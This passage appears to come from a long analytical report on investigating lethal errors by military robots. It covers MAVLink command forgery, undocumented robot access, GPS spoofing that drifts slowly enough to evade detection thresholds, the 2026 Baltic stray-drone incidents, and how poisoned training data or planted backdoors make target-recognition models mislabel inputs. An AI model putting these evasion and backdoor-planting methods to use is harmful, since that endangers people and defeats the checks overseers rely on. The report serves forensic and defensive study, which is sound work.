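All this evidence concerns weapons that a rich military developed slowly and at great expense, but many drones in current wars contain commercial or hobby parts. Ukraine, for instance, used the open-source autopilot ArduPilot in the drones that attacked Russian airfields in June 2025, according to the technology news site 404 Media.

ArduPilot communicates with its control station through MAVLink, a message format for drones. Konapalli, Ben Othmane and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* that MAVLink has neither encryption nor authentication by default. A stranger who can get a correctly formed message to the drone may therefore be able to give it an order, resend an old one, or send the operator false status reports. Earlier researchers they cite used false messages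 to disable a drone's mission or make it hover in place. Users can switch on message signing, which authenticates orders, and an army can also run the whole connection through an encrypted military radio. Investigators therefore need to know how the owner had set up the connection at the time of the incident, because the use of MAVLink alone does not establish that outsiders could control the weapon.

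Konapalli and colleagues traced what happens after a message gets through, following an incoming order through ArduPilot's code to the motors, first in a simulator and then on a real flight computer. The autopilot combines its sensor readings into an estimate of the drone's position and compares this with the target position. One control loop turns the gap into a desired speed, and further loops turn the speed into an acceleration, a tilt and finally motor power. Each loop acts on the target it receives without checking that it is genuine. If an attacker changes the target in mid-flight, the drone will fly to the wrong place even if every later calculation is correct.

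An attack of this kind would leave no altered software behind. The log might show a valid order that the drone carried out properly, just as it would after an operator's mistake. Authentication would help to distinguish an attack from a mistake, because an order with a valid authentication code must have come from someone who held the key.

ArduPilot also has a backlog of ordinary defects. Konapalli and colleagues describe monthly automated scans that found 889 defects over four years, 431 of which were unresolved when the scans stopped in 2019. Many of them were probably harmless, and developers may have fixed others since. But ArduPilot runs on more than a million vehicles, so a serious flaw could affect many of them.

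The manufacturer of an imported robot may also have kept a way to access it. In 2023 US Marines tested a robot dog carrying a rocket launcher. The military news site The War Zone identified it as apparently a Go1, a cheap model from the Chinese company Unitree. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the Go1 came with an undocumented remote-access service. The manufacturer, or anyone else with the right access key, could use it to take control of an affected robot that was online. Later that year they described a flaw in the Bluetooth set-up of newer Unitree robots, including humanoids. These robots all had the same built-in keys, and an infected robot could infect others nearby.

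There is no public evidence that anyone used these flaws against an armed robot, and an army could have removed the service or kept the robot offline. Still, the Go1 case shows a problem for investigators, who would normally compare a robot's software with the official version. That comparison would not expose the remote-access service, because the service was part of the official version. Its presence also does not prove bad intent, because a company may install such a service to help customers and neglect to document or protect it.

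### Flaws found by AI

AI has made the search for software flaws much faster in 2026. Liang and colleagues, for example, found 105 logic flaws in ArduPilot and PX4. An expert used to have to read the code to notice that two parts of a program were inconsistent. Here, language models did the first search, so the researchers could start from a list of tested candidates.

Attackers can use the same methods if they have a copy of the software. Anyone can download an open-source autopilot. To get a secret military program, an enemy would have to steal a copy or recover one from a captured robot, and would then usually have only the machine code, which is harder to understand than source code. Weapon robots get lost in battle fairly often, so secrecy probably does more to delay these attacks than to prevent them.

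Fixing a flaw takes longer than finding it, especially in weapons. Programmers have to write a correction, testers have to check that it does not break anything else, and somebody has to install it on every vehicle, including those at the front. Even in wartime, the corrected Patriot software took ten days to reach Dhahran. AI can also help write corrections, but installing them still means travelling to forward bases and taking vehicles out of service.

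Weapon programmes also have fewer people to manage these repairs. GAO asked 48 programmes about their staff, and 37 reported reductions. One programme office had lost 38 percent of its core personnel in a year and replaced only a third of them. People are therefore probably finding flaws in weapons faster than they are fixing them. This is an inference from slow updates, late tests and thin staffing, since no public count compares flaws found in fielded weapons with flaws fixed. Faster searches could still make weapons safer in the long run if developers run them before delivery, when corrections are cheap.

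Investigators can now conclude less from a long list of flaws than they once could, because a team with good AI tools may find dozens of vulnerabilities in the sentry vehicle within days of the shooting. Most will have nothing to do with the deaths.

### Whether anyone can secure a complex weapon

The philosopher Michał Klincewicz argues that vulnerability to hacking is built into autonomous weapons. His paper *Autonomous Weapons Systems, the Frame Problem and Computer Security* (2015) begins with a moral argument for such weapons, that machines do not disobey orders out of fear or rage. To replace a soldier, however, a machine would have to solve the frame problem, which means identifying which of the countless facts around it matter to its decision. It would also have to represent those facts in a form it can use. Klincewicz expects any solution to require very complex software, which he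 believes will be critically vulnerable to hacking. A hacked weapon, like a disobedient soldier, may act outside the chain of command, so the supposed moral advantage disappears.

The audits fit this argument quite well. Its most important step, from complexity to critical vulnerability, depends on the assumption that a flaw anywhere in the software can put the whole weapon at risk. One can also object that remotely controlled weapons run complex software too, and that an autonomous robot may need fewer messages from outside, which leaves an attacker less to forge.

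The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested a way around this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which started in 2012. The programme worked on a small quadcopter and on Little Bird, a full-size Boeing helicopter that can fly without a pilot. At first, hackers working for the programme could easily take over the aircraft. The engineers then split the helicopter's software into parts and ran them on seL4, a very small operating system core that controls which memory each program may use and which programs may communicate.

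Mathematicians and programmers had proved that the code of seL4 meets its specification. Their proof covers every possible input, whereas testers try many inputs and hope that the rest behave similarly. A computer checks each step of the proof. The engineers only had to confine the complicated camera software, without proving anything about it, so that an intruder who took it over could not reach the flight controls from there.

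*Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Kevin Hartnett, Quanta Magazine, 2016) describes the test. In the summer of 2015 the hackers had six weeks with Little Bird and more access to its computers than a real enemy could expect. They started with control of one part of the system but could not break out of it or disturb the helicopter's operation. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) reports a further trial in February 2017, in which hostile camera software and a virus on a memory stick inserted during maintenance attacked Little Bird in flight. The attacks compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight.

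This is strong evidence that one flaw in a complex machine need not expose all of it. One team's failed attack does not show that every attack would fail, but here the proof supports and explains the test result.

Some of the proof's gaps are technical. It assumes that the processor works as its manufacturer describes, so a sabotaged chip could defeat it. It also does not rule out timing leaks, where a program learns a secret by measuring how long another program takes. The labor required used to be a major obstacle too. Klein and colleagues estimated that the proofs for seL4 took 18 person-years for 8,700 lines of code. AI systems can now write proofs that a computer checks, so such proofs probably take much less work than they did.

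The more serious gap is that a proof only compares a program with its specification, which may be wrong. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado applied its classification rules correctly, and a proof would have confirmed this. The sentry vehicle's software would also pass, even though it reloaded an old map, unless its specification required a recent one. A proven program would still accept anyone with a valid password, and proving that it handles memory safely would not protect it from a false navigation signal.

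Confinement also protects a weapon robot less than it protected Little Bird. The helicopter could fly its route safely even when an intruder controlled its camera, but a weapon robot may use its camera to choose targets. An intruder confined to the camera software cannot tamper with the fire control program, but can perhaps send it a false picture of enemy soldiers. Designers could require a second, independent sensor to confirm the target before the robot fires, although they would then have to secure that sensor too.

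Klincewicz therefore seems to be wrong about the parts of a weapon whose functions can be specified exactly, such as checking a signature, keeping programs apart, or preventing fire outside a zone. His argument is stronger for the software that interprets the scene, because nobody has managed to write an exact specification of what a hostile soldier looks like, and software can't be proved correct without a specification.

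## Jamming and false navigation signals

An enemy can send a military robot far off course without breaking into its computer, by interfering with its navigation signals. Investigators may later find that every program matches the official version, every part works, and nobody sent an unauthorised order.

Satellite navigation is especially vulnerable because its signals travel about 20,000 kilometres and arrive so faint that a low-power transmitter nearby can jam or spoof them.

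### How a wrong position can look right

A navigation satellite broadcasts its own position and the time of sending. The receiver compares that time with its own clock and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get a distance. But the receiver's clock is cheap and always slightly wrong, and an error of one microsecond changes every distance by 300 metres. For each satellite, therefore,

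measured distance = true distance + clock error + noise,

with the clock error converted into metres. The noise comes from the atmosphere, reflections off buildings and the receiver's own electronics. The clock error is the same for every satellite because the receiver uses one clock for all of them. That leaves four unknowns, the receiver's three coordinates and its clock error, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

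A receiver with distance measurements from more than four satellites can also check whether they agree. If a faulty satellite produces a distance that is 500 metres too long, for example, no single position will fit all the measurements, and the receiver can discard the one that doesn't fit.

A careful spoofer can defeat this check by falsifying all the distances together. To make the sentry vehicle appear 60 metres east of its true position, the false signals must make a satellite low in the eastern sky seem nearly 60 metres closer and one low in the west nearly 60 metres farther away. The distance to a satellite directly overhead hardly changes. These changes shift the signals' arrival times by at most a fifth of a microsecond. All the measurements then fit a single point 60 metres east of the vehicle, with no more error than usual.

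Civilian signals are the easiest to forge because their format is public. Military GPS signals are encrypted, so an outsider cannot generate new ones, and Europe's Galileo satellites now authenticate the data in one of their civilian signals. Neither measure fully prevents an attacker from recording real signals and rebroadcasting them after a delay.

### Signs and effects of jamming

Jamming is much easier to notice than false signals. The log will probably show the number of usable satellites falling to zero while radio noise rises. A broken antenna cable also cuts off the signals, but it does not raise the noise or affect other vehicles. The complaints from units near the sentry vehicle's base therefore suggest interference rather than a fault in the vehicle. They do not show whether the interference contributed to the shooting.

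A jammed robot has to navigate by its motion sensors, whose small errors add up. A light drone can measure its heading and speed through the air, but without an outside reference it cannot easily measure how far the wind is carrying it. A steady crosswind of 10 metres per second would push it 36 kilometres sideways in an hour if uncorrected. Jamming can therefore make a drone drift into another country without anyone choosing where it goes.

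How much interference a drone can withstand depends partly on its antenna. Meduza's *Poland’s unwanted visitors* explains that better drones combine signals from several antenna elements to resist interference, while the cheap Russian decoys that crossed into Poland in September 2025 probably had only basic antennas.

### Comparing the satellites with the motion sensors

Motion sensors also offer a way to catch a spoofer. The navigation software takes its last estimate of the robot's position, adds the movement that the sensors have measured since, and predicts where the robot should be now. It then compares the satellite position with this prediction:

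score = (difference ÷ expected spread)²

The expected spread is the standard deviation of the difference when everything is working. It accounts for errors in both the satellite receiver and the motion sensors. If these errors follow a bell curve, 99 percent of scores lie below about 6.6.

If the expected spread is 10 metres and a false signal suddenly moves the sentry vehicle's apparent position by 60 metres, the score is (60 ÷ 10)² = 36. Ordinary errors would produce a score that high about twice in a billion checks, so the software should reject the satellite position and raise an alarm. A high score doesn't prove spoofing, since a faulty receiver or a strong reflection can also cause a jump. Designers also can't treat every score above 6.6 as an attack, because with one check a second, ordinary noise would set off about 36 false alarms an hour.

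A spoofer can avoid a sudden jump by moving the false position gradually. After each check, the software blends the satellite position into its own estimate and makes the next prediction from there. Suppose it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the satellite position every second, and the false position drifts east at one metre per second. The difference between the predicted and satellite positions levels off at 10 metres, because a tenth of that equals the one metre of drift each second. Without noise, the score never rises above 1. After 69 seconds the vehicle's estimated position is 60 metres wrong, the same error as in the sudden jump. With random noise, about six scores in 100 would exceed the threshold instead of the usual one, an increase that an operator could easily overlook.

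If the robot recorded these differences, investigators can apply the same check to their average. Ordinary errors go in both directions and mostly cancel out, so the average of 69 independent ones has an expected spread of 10 ÷ √69, or about 1.2 metres. In this attack the differences average about 8.7 metres, which gives a score above 50. But a drift of only 10 centimetres per second would produce the same 60-metre error in about ten minutes and score just under 6, which is too low for even this later check to detect.

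Other records might still reveal such a slow attack. The sentry vehicle's wheel sensors would show that it stood still during the ten minutes in which its calculated position moved 60 metres. A surveyor can measure where it is parked. Other receivers nearby may have recorded a similar shift, and if the vehicle has several antenna elements, their raw data may show that all the supposed satellite signals came from the same direction.

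Investigators can also use measurements made by outsiders. The National Land Survey of Finland, for instance, has put a receiver on an aircraft to measure interference at different altitudes. Such a receiver could show which signals were present in an area even if the robot's records burned.

### The Texas demonstration

In December 2011, Iran captured an American surveillance drone and claimed to have deceived its navigation. Six months later, Todd Humphreys and a team from the University of Texas at Austin showed that spoofing works on a flying drone. At White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, they transmitted false GPS signals to a small hovering helicopter drone from a hilltop about 600 metres away. The signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot made it descend. A safety pilot took manual control shortly before it would have hit the ground.

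*Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control via GPS Spoofing* (Kerns, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2014) counts a drone as captured once the attacker can control the position and velocity that its navigation system calculates. The attacker still cannot control the motors directly and has to work through the drone's autopilot. To push a drone east, for example, the attacker makes it appear too far west, and the autopilot flies it east to correct an error that does not exist. A covert attack, which stays within the drone's normal errors, requires the attacker to know quite accurately where the drone is and how fast it is moving.

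The demonstration proved that capture is possible, but the conditions were easy. The drone used civilian signals, hovered in one place and was close to the transmitter. Steering a fast drone across tens of kilometres to a chosen building would be much harder, because the attacker would have to keep tracking it and adjusting the signals.

### Checking whether a robot moves as it should

A robot's own physics offers another check. A quadrotor with a given weight, shape and control program can respond to an order to turn only in certain ways. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, call these regularities control invariants. They describe them with two equations:

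next state = A × current state + B × target

expected reading = C × current state + D × target

The state covers quantities such as the vehicle's angle and position. A, B, C and D are tables of numbers that the team fits to data from test flights or drives. While the robot is moving, added code calculates the expected sensor reading in each control cycle and compares it with the actual one. The code adds up the differences over a short window and raises an alarm if the total passes a threshold. The total resets to zero at the end of each window so that a passing gust of wind doesn't cause an alarm.

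The team's main example is an attack that used sound to disrupt a quadrotor's gyroscope. The gyroscope's readings swung wildly, the autopilot corrected for movements that had not happened, and the drone crashed. The values the equations predicted swung much less, and the method detected the attack from the difference. Choi and colleagues applied the method to 11 vehicles, including drones with four and six rotors and ground rovers. It detected false sensor readings, false control signals and corrupted settings. It slowed the control program by less than 2.3 percent and raised no false alarms in normal operation.

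The method seems less suited to a slow navigation attack. A gradual false drift closely resembles the effect of wind, and an attacker who keeps the error below the threshold in every window can continue indefinitely. Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman demonstrated such attacks in 2019. *SAVIOR*, by Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020), responded with more realistic equations of motion and a running total of the error that does not reset at fixed intervals. Later work has shifted from detecting attacks towards recovering from them. Choi and colleagues proposed in 2020 to replace an attacked sensor's readings with calculated ones, and in 2024 Dash and colleagues added a step that identifies which sensors are under attack.

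That last step could also help investigators, who can run this kind of analysis on a log after the event. But a detector that allows for normal errors will also miss an attack that imitates them, so better detectors mainly force the attacker to work more slowly.

### Stray drones in the Baltic region, 2026

In 2026 Ukraine attacked Russian ports on the Baltic Sea with long-range exploding drones, and some of the drones came down in neighbouring countries. The port of Ust-Luga, one of the targets, is less than 50 kilometres from the Estonian power plant at Auvere, so a drone does not have to stray far to cross into Estonia.

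The first crash that spring was on 23 March, near Lake Lavysas in Lithuania. According to *The Baltic states respond to incidents involving Ukrainian drones* (2026), an analysis from the Warsaw research centre OSW, Russian electronic warfare probably sent the drone off course during an attack on the Russian oil terminal at Primorsk. Two days later, one drone crashed in the Krāslava district of Latvia and another hit the chimney at Auvere and exploded. Nobody was hurt. On 29 March, two more came down in south-eastern Finland.

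On 30 March Ukraine's foreign ministry apologised to Finland and called Russian interference "the most likely cause", DW reported. The next day foreign minister Andrii Sybiha went further, saying "with certainty" that Russia had acted deliberately in all these cases. He cited intelligence that Russia was diverting drones towards the Baltic states for propaganda, according to Euromaidan Press' *Kyiv accuses Russia of redirecting drones into Finland and Baltics* (2026).

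The most damaging incident came on 7 May, when two drones entered Latvia from Russia and struck an oil depot at Rezekne, about 40 kilometres inside the country. They damaged four empty storage tanks but injured no one. The defence minister resigned on 10 May and the prime minister on 14 May, after criticism that the country's air defences were inadequate. Sybiha confirmed that the drones were Ukrainian and blamed Russian electronic warfare for "deliberately diverting Ukrainian drones from their targets in Russia". *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) calls this the strongest public confirmation so far that Russia redirects drones as a tactic.

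Any country under attack wants to divert drones from their targets, and jamming them is a deliberate act. The dispute is over whether Russia also chose where the drones went. Sybiha had claimed in March that it did, but his statement about Rezekne is weaker and could be true even if Russia only meant to protect its ports.

Reuters' *Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank* (2026) reports that Russia's ambassador responded by telling the UN Security Council that Ukraine planned to launch drones from Latvia and other Baltic states, and by warning that Russia would fire back. Russia's foreign intelligence service said that Latvia had agreed to the plan. Latvia's envoy called the ambassador's comments "pure fiction". Two Russian embassies did not answer questions from Reuters about the stray drones.

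On 19 May a Romanian fighter jet on NATO duty shot down a suspected Ukrainian drone over Estonia, and the next day an air alert sent Lithuanian members of parliament into shelters (Reuters' *Drone incursions sow fear, chaos along NATO's Baltic and Finnish borders* (2026) gives a timeline). A French jet shot down another drone over Latvia on 8 June, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Redirecting Ukrainian Drones Into NATO Airspace*. Sytas and Golubkova (2026) report in *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* that at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on the night before 11 November. On 27 November a drone briefly crossed into Latvia, which sent up an interceptor drone. The interceptor returned without establishing where the first drone had come from, according to Cole's *Two NATO states sound drone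 alert, scramble fighter jets* (2026).

### Loss of course or deliberate steering

Russian interference could have sent these drones astray in several ways. Jamming could have left them to drift. A transmitter near a port could have given every receiver in the area the same false position, pushing drones off course but not towards any particular target. Or a Russian crew could have tracked individual drones and steered them into a neighbouring country, using roughly the method the Texas team used at short range.

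The most detailed official finding favours jamming, at least in Finland. Lehto (2026), in *Finland says GNSS jamming, wind caused Ukrainian drones to enter its airspace*, reports on an inquiry by the police and border guard into four drones found in March and April. The investigators concluded that all four were Ukrainian, that nobody had aimed them at Finland, and that strong jamming over the eastern Gulf of Finland, combined with the weather, had thrown them off course. Someone choosing where a drone lands is unlikely to rely on wind, so the finding counts against Sybiha's claim that Russia had steered the drones in every case, though it doesn't settle what happened at Rezekne.

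Estonia learned much less from the drone at Auvere. On the day of the crash, officials described the drone as part of a Ukrainian attack on Ust-Luga, as ERR News' *EDF commander* reported. Prosecutors closed the case in October without establishing the drone's origin, because the collision and explosion had destroyed too much of it. They found no sign of a deliberate attack on Estonia, according to Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026). The officials' early account may well be right, but investigators could not confirm it from the wreckage. Finnish investigators may have had more to examine, because only one of the four drones that fell in Finland exploded, although all four carried explosives, as Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026) reports.

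Russian drones can also end up in a NATO country without Russia wanting them there. In September, a NATO jet shot one down over Lithuania. The Lithuanian president said it was probably on its way to Ukraine when Ukrainian electronic warfare diverted it (The Moscow Times, *Drone Downed in Lithuania Was Russian and Likely Aimed at Ukraine*, 2026). Few people would conclude that Ukraine meant to send it to Lithuania.

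Several Baltic politicians nevertheless share Ukraine's view. Estonia's foreign minister said in May that Russia was "directing" the drones, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is “directing” Ukrainian drones into NATO territory, Estonian foreign minister says* (2026). *Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, published by the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, calls claims of systematic takeover and redirection "likely exaggerated" and navigation errors from electronic disruption more plausible in most cases. According to the paper, relatively few of the hundreds of drones Ukraine has launched towards north-western Russia have strayed. This fits accidental loss, but it would also fit occasional steering.

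The places the drones hit are also weak evidence. Most of the stray drones crashed in open fields or flew back out, although the power plant and oil depot that were hit look like chosen targets. Ukraine's choice of routes may also have contributed. A senior Swedish military source told Reuters that Ukraine deliberately flew drones close to the Baltic border because Russia would not want to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denied this. If it is true, a small navigation error would have been enough to take a drone across the border.

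Public evidence therefore indicates that Russian interference probably caused many of these incidents, but does not show that Russia chose where the drones came down. The intelligence that Ukraine cites might show this, but Ukraine does not appear to have published it. A receiver log showing a false position that shifted in step with a drone's movements could help a great deal, as could recordings of the signals near the border or an intercepted order to a Russian crew. A log showing only a loss of signal followed by a long drift downwind would suggest that nobody was steering the drone.

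## Fooling or corrupting the learned model

The sentry vehicle could have had an accurate position fix and still killed two soldiers because its software labelled the patrol hostile. If a learned model produced that label, investigators may check the whole program and find no mistake.

The board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss could read the Patriot's classification rules, but a learned model has no such written rules. The model starts with random numbers, called weights. A training program shows it thousands of labelled pictures and, after each batch, adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct labels more likely. A finished model may have millions of weights, and a single label can depend on most of them. Avin and Amadae (2019), in *Autonomy and machine learning at the interface of nuclear weapons*, point out that developers can scrutinise the training program, but can't scrutinise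 the learned behaviour as closely as written rules.

A model can mislabel a picture without malfunctioning. If its makers promised 99 percent accuracy, it can get one picture in a hundred wrong and still perform as promised. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) therefore lists "benign but harmful behavior" alongside poisoning and other attacks as a possible cause of an incident.

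### Honest errors, misleading patterns and poisoned data

Accidental errors often come from scenes that differ from the training pictures. Suppose the sentry vehicle's developers had many pictures of friendly soldiers at the base gate in daylight, but few of soldiers leaving a forest at night. In the thermal image, the patrol might then have looked more like the enemy examples, even though nobody had tampered with the software, the data or the scene. The evidence would be a gap in the training data and a cluster of similar mistakes. If volunteers in the same clothing walk the same route while the launcher is unloaded, the model should mislabel many of them too.

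An enemy can also make an object or pattern that causes the model to err, such as a printed panel at the edge of the forest. Researchers call this an adversarial example. As with false navigation signals, the robot's software is unchanged, and the evidence is in the scene. Recorded images may show the panel, and searchers may find it. If investigators cover the panel in a recorded image and the model's label becomes correct, the panel probably contributed to the error. This does not prove intent, since a shadow or a reflective strap can have the same effect. A panel with no other plausible purpose is better evidence of intent, especially if searchers find several.

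Poisoning corrupts the model during training. The attacker adds altered examples to the training data, often to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only with a chosen trigger. For example, they might add pictures of enemy trucks with a yellow square on the door and label them "friendly". The model learns to treat the square as a sign of a friend but still recognises ordinary trucks, so normal tests reveal little. In *Delta-Influence* (2024), most of the attacks on one standard image collection altered only 500 images, or 1 percent. Some attacks leave every label correct and change the pictures too subtly for a person to notice. The evidence may be in the training data, the records of who supplied it, the weights, or a trigger visible in the images from the night of the shooting.

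Even a confirmed trigger does not prove sabotage, because ordinary training can produce one by accident. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) describes unattacked models that mislabel many different pictures when the same small change is made to each. *EX-RAY* (2021) tries to separate these natural backdoors from planted ones by checking whether the trigger resembles a normal difference between two kinds of object. If adding a shape like a gun barrel makes a model label tractors as tanks, the backdoor is probably natural, because barrels help to distinguish tanks from tractors. A yellow square with the same effect is more suspicious. An enemy who discovers a natural backdoor can also exploit it, so an attack is possible without tampering with the model.

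### Undetectable backdoors

An army that buys a model from a contractor has to trust whoever trained it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a malicious trainer can sometimes plant a backdoor so that no efficient test of the finished model can tell it from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The proofs assume that certain mathematical problems, including some that modern encryption relies on, have no efficient solution.

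One of their methods works on any model, but it is guaranteed to stay hidden only from customers who just submit inputs and look at the outputs. The trainer adds a check for a digital signature, and the model misbehaves only when an input contains a valid one. It is practically impossible to find even one such input without the secret key. A customer who examines the model's internals might notice the signature check, because this method does not disguise it.

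Another method survives full inspection of the weights and the training data, but the proof covers only simple networks with one hidden layer. One such network computes

answer = sign of [w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + w₂ cos(2π(g₂·x + b₂)) + …]

The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each point in a picture. The trainer draws each g, another list of numbers, at random before training and keeps it fixed. Training sets the w values. To calculate g·x, the network multiplies the matching entries of g and x and adds the products.

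An honest trainer draws the g values from a bell curve, while a malicious one draws them from a distribution that looks the same but depends on a secret key. Adding the key to x changes every g·x by roughly a whole number plus one half. The whole number has no effect on the cosine, but the half reverses its sign, so every term changes sign and the answer flips from "friendly" to "hostile". The malicious trainer can run the agreed program on the agreed data and needs to tamper only with the random numbers.

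Investigators who have only a finished model of this kind can never rule out a backdoor. A scan that finds nothing rules out cruder backdoors at most. But to use the backdoor, the attacker has to add the key to a picture. If investigators recover both the altered picture and the original, the difference between them is the key. They can add it to other pictures, and if it changes their labels too, that is strong evidence of a backdoor. This would not work against the signature method, where each input needs its own signature. It seems hard to add an exact list of numbers to a picture by placing objects in front of a camera, so an attacker would probably need access to the video data.

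Target recognition normally uses much deeper networks, and research in 2026 has come closer to covering them. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports backdoors in modern networks that resisted defences based on examining the weights, but it does not fully prove that they are undetectable. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that backdoors in some deep networks are undetectable, even to a tester with unlimited computing time. The proof requires a first layer that compresses the input at random and stays fixed during training, but image-recognition networks usually train that layer too. The backdoor also has a different effect, making two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

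Bogdanov and colleagues also point out a weakness in the 2022 cosine method. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well as those made with the key, so the key gives the trainer no special power.

An investigator's prospects are better if the attacker could only slip labelled examples into someone else's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that the investigator can then reconstruct the rule for what counts as a trigger. If the attacker's examples were enough to teach the rule to the original model, a similar set will teach it to a copy. The investigator needs full access to the model and about as many labelled examples as the attacker used, but after one shooting there may be only one example of the trigger. The proof does not cover trainers who tamper with the random numbers or write the weights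 directly, so it does not contradict the 2022 result.

### Training records and removal without detection

An army can make up for some of what it can't see in the finished model by keeping provenance records of where the training data came from, who labelled it, and which program and random numbers the trainer used. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that the customer supply the random numbers, or that several independent servers generate them together. The trainer could then prove mathematically that it ran the agreed program. This requires extra computing and works only if the customer knows which program to ask for, and an army that hires a contractor for its expertise may not know.

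Good records also let investigators train a new model on the same data with different random numbers after a lethal error, then test it on the images that led to the error. If the error disappears, tampering with the original random numbers becomes more plausible, although models that nobody has tampered with also differ somewhat between training runs. If the error recurs, the data are the more likely source. They may be poisoned or contain too few pictures of friendly soldiers at night.

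Another response is to disable a possible backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proposed adding random noise to several copies of each input and averaging the answers, so that the noise masks any small secret change to the input. According to *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024), this can fail because a malicious trainer can corrupt the answers for all inputs close to a chosen one, including its noisy copies.

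They offer a different approach that doesn't require finding out which inputs the program gets wrong, and compare it to washing one's hands without being able to see the germs. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers for a random 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results, which cancels out the u. Each attempt uses the program three times, so it fails at most 45 percent of the time. After many attempts with different values of u, the most common answer is almost certainly correct.

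The method works because addition has a simple structure, so one question can be replaced with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for tasks where the correct answers nearly follow certain simple mathematical functions. Recognising a soldier in a thermal image is probably not such a task, so these proofs do not yet protect an armed robot. Investigators who try any cleaning method should keep an untouched copy of the model. If the cleaned version labels the patrol correctly, that does not prove there was a backdoor, because cleaning can also correct an accidental error.

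### Tracing an error to its training data

If the training data still exist, investigators can look for the examples that caused the error. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) describes the first tool for this, which needs the wrongly labelled picture, the model and the complete training data. The tool estimates how each training example affected the model's weights, then uses these estimates to split the examples into two groups. It adjusts the model to "unlearn" one group and checks how confidently the model still gives the wrong label. If the confidence does not fall, the tool rules out that group. It repeats the process with the remaining examples until it can rule out no more.

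In one test, the model's average score corresponded to about 91 percent confidence in the attacker's label. Unlearning an innocent group raised this to about 98 percent, while unlearning a poisoned group lowered it to about 0.1 percent.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4 percent of the examples the tool flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8 percent of the poisoned examples. One of the attacks planted a backdoor in a face recognition model with ordinary eyeglasses as the trigger, so a physical object seen by a camera can be a trigger. An older method, which estimates the influence of each example separately, scored below 69 percent on both measures in a small test. On a larger model, it had not finished after 15 days.

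Even a highly accurate method can wrongly flag many pictures. In a test with about 1.28 million pictures, 10 percent of them poisoned, 99.1 percent of the flagged pictures were poisoned, but more than 1,000 clean ones were flagged too. Investigators should therefore not accuse a data supplier because of a few flagged pictures.

The tool can also help distinguish poisoning from the other explanations. If unlearning either group changes the wrong label, it reports that the error had a different cause. Shan and colleagues tested this on deliberately misleading inputs and on honest errors, and the tool never wrongly reported poisoning. But they warn of "false flag" attacks, in which someone designs an input that makes the tool implicate an innocent supplier. They want reliable provenance records and a human check before anyone acts on the result.

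Shan and colleagues tested the tool against attackers who knew how it worked and disguised the poisoned examples as normal ones. The disguise mostly weakened the attack itself. In one case, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5 to 28.3 percent, and 95.9 percent of the examples the tool flagged were actually poisoned.

Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) later extended tracing to models that several participants train together without sharing their data, as a fleet of robots might. Their method, described in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, looks for the participants who poisoned the model. They prove that it can separate malicious from honest participants under a formal definition of poisoning, and report successful tests on five datasets.

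Newer attacks may still defeat such tools. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter that removes poisoned examples from collections of paired pictures and text before a model is trained on them. The filter caught every poisoned example in one standard attack, but only 12.67 percent after the researchers adapted that attack to the filter. This filter is different from the 2022 tracing tool, but the result is a reason to doubt that a tool's success against known attacks will hold against an enemy who has studied it.

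### Drones that keep learning in flight

Tracing becomes harder if a robot changes its own model during a mission. The copy at the ground station is soon outdated, and the current one may be lost in a crash. *FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik et al., 2026) presents a method for investigating such crashes without the wreckage.

Their main example is a drone that follows enemy tanks and keeps training on the pictures it takes, treating its own labels as correct. The enemy puts a distinctive mark on the tanks, and the drone gradually learns to rely on it. When a tank then appears without the mark, the drone loses its target and hovers in place, where the enemy can shoot it down or capture it. Nobody broke into the drone, and the model that the ground station tested before the flight is clean.

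Before a flight, FIRA analyses the drone's program and draws a causal graph, a map of which parts can influence which others. The graph includes the learned model as well as ordinary software, so it can connect a camera image to a label, a steering command and a change in motor power. FIRA divides each layer of the model into groups of neurons (small calculating units) that detect the same visual feature, and ranks the groups by how strongly they affect each label.

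The drone cannot transmit its whole model after every update. One layer is about 5.5 megabytes, which a typical long-range drone radio would take between nine seconds and three minutes to send. FIRA therefore sends only the highest-ranked groups and selected messages between the drone's software modules.

After a crash, FIRA looks for the moment a motor began to behave abnormally. It follows the recorded messages backwards through the graph to check whether a decision by the model led to the abnormal behaviour. Then it inserts the latest neuron groups into the ground station's old copy of the model and uses an existing tool to scan the result for a backdoor.

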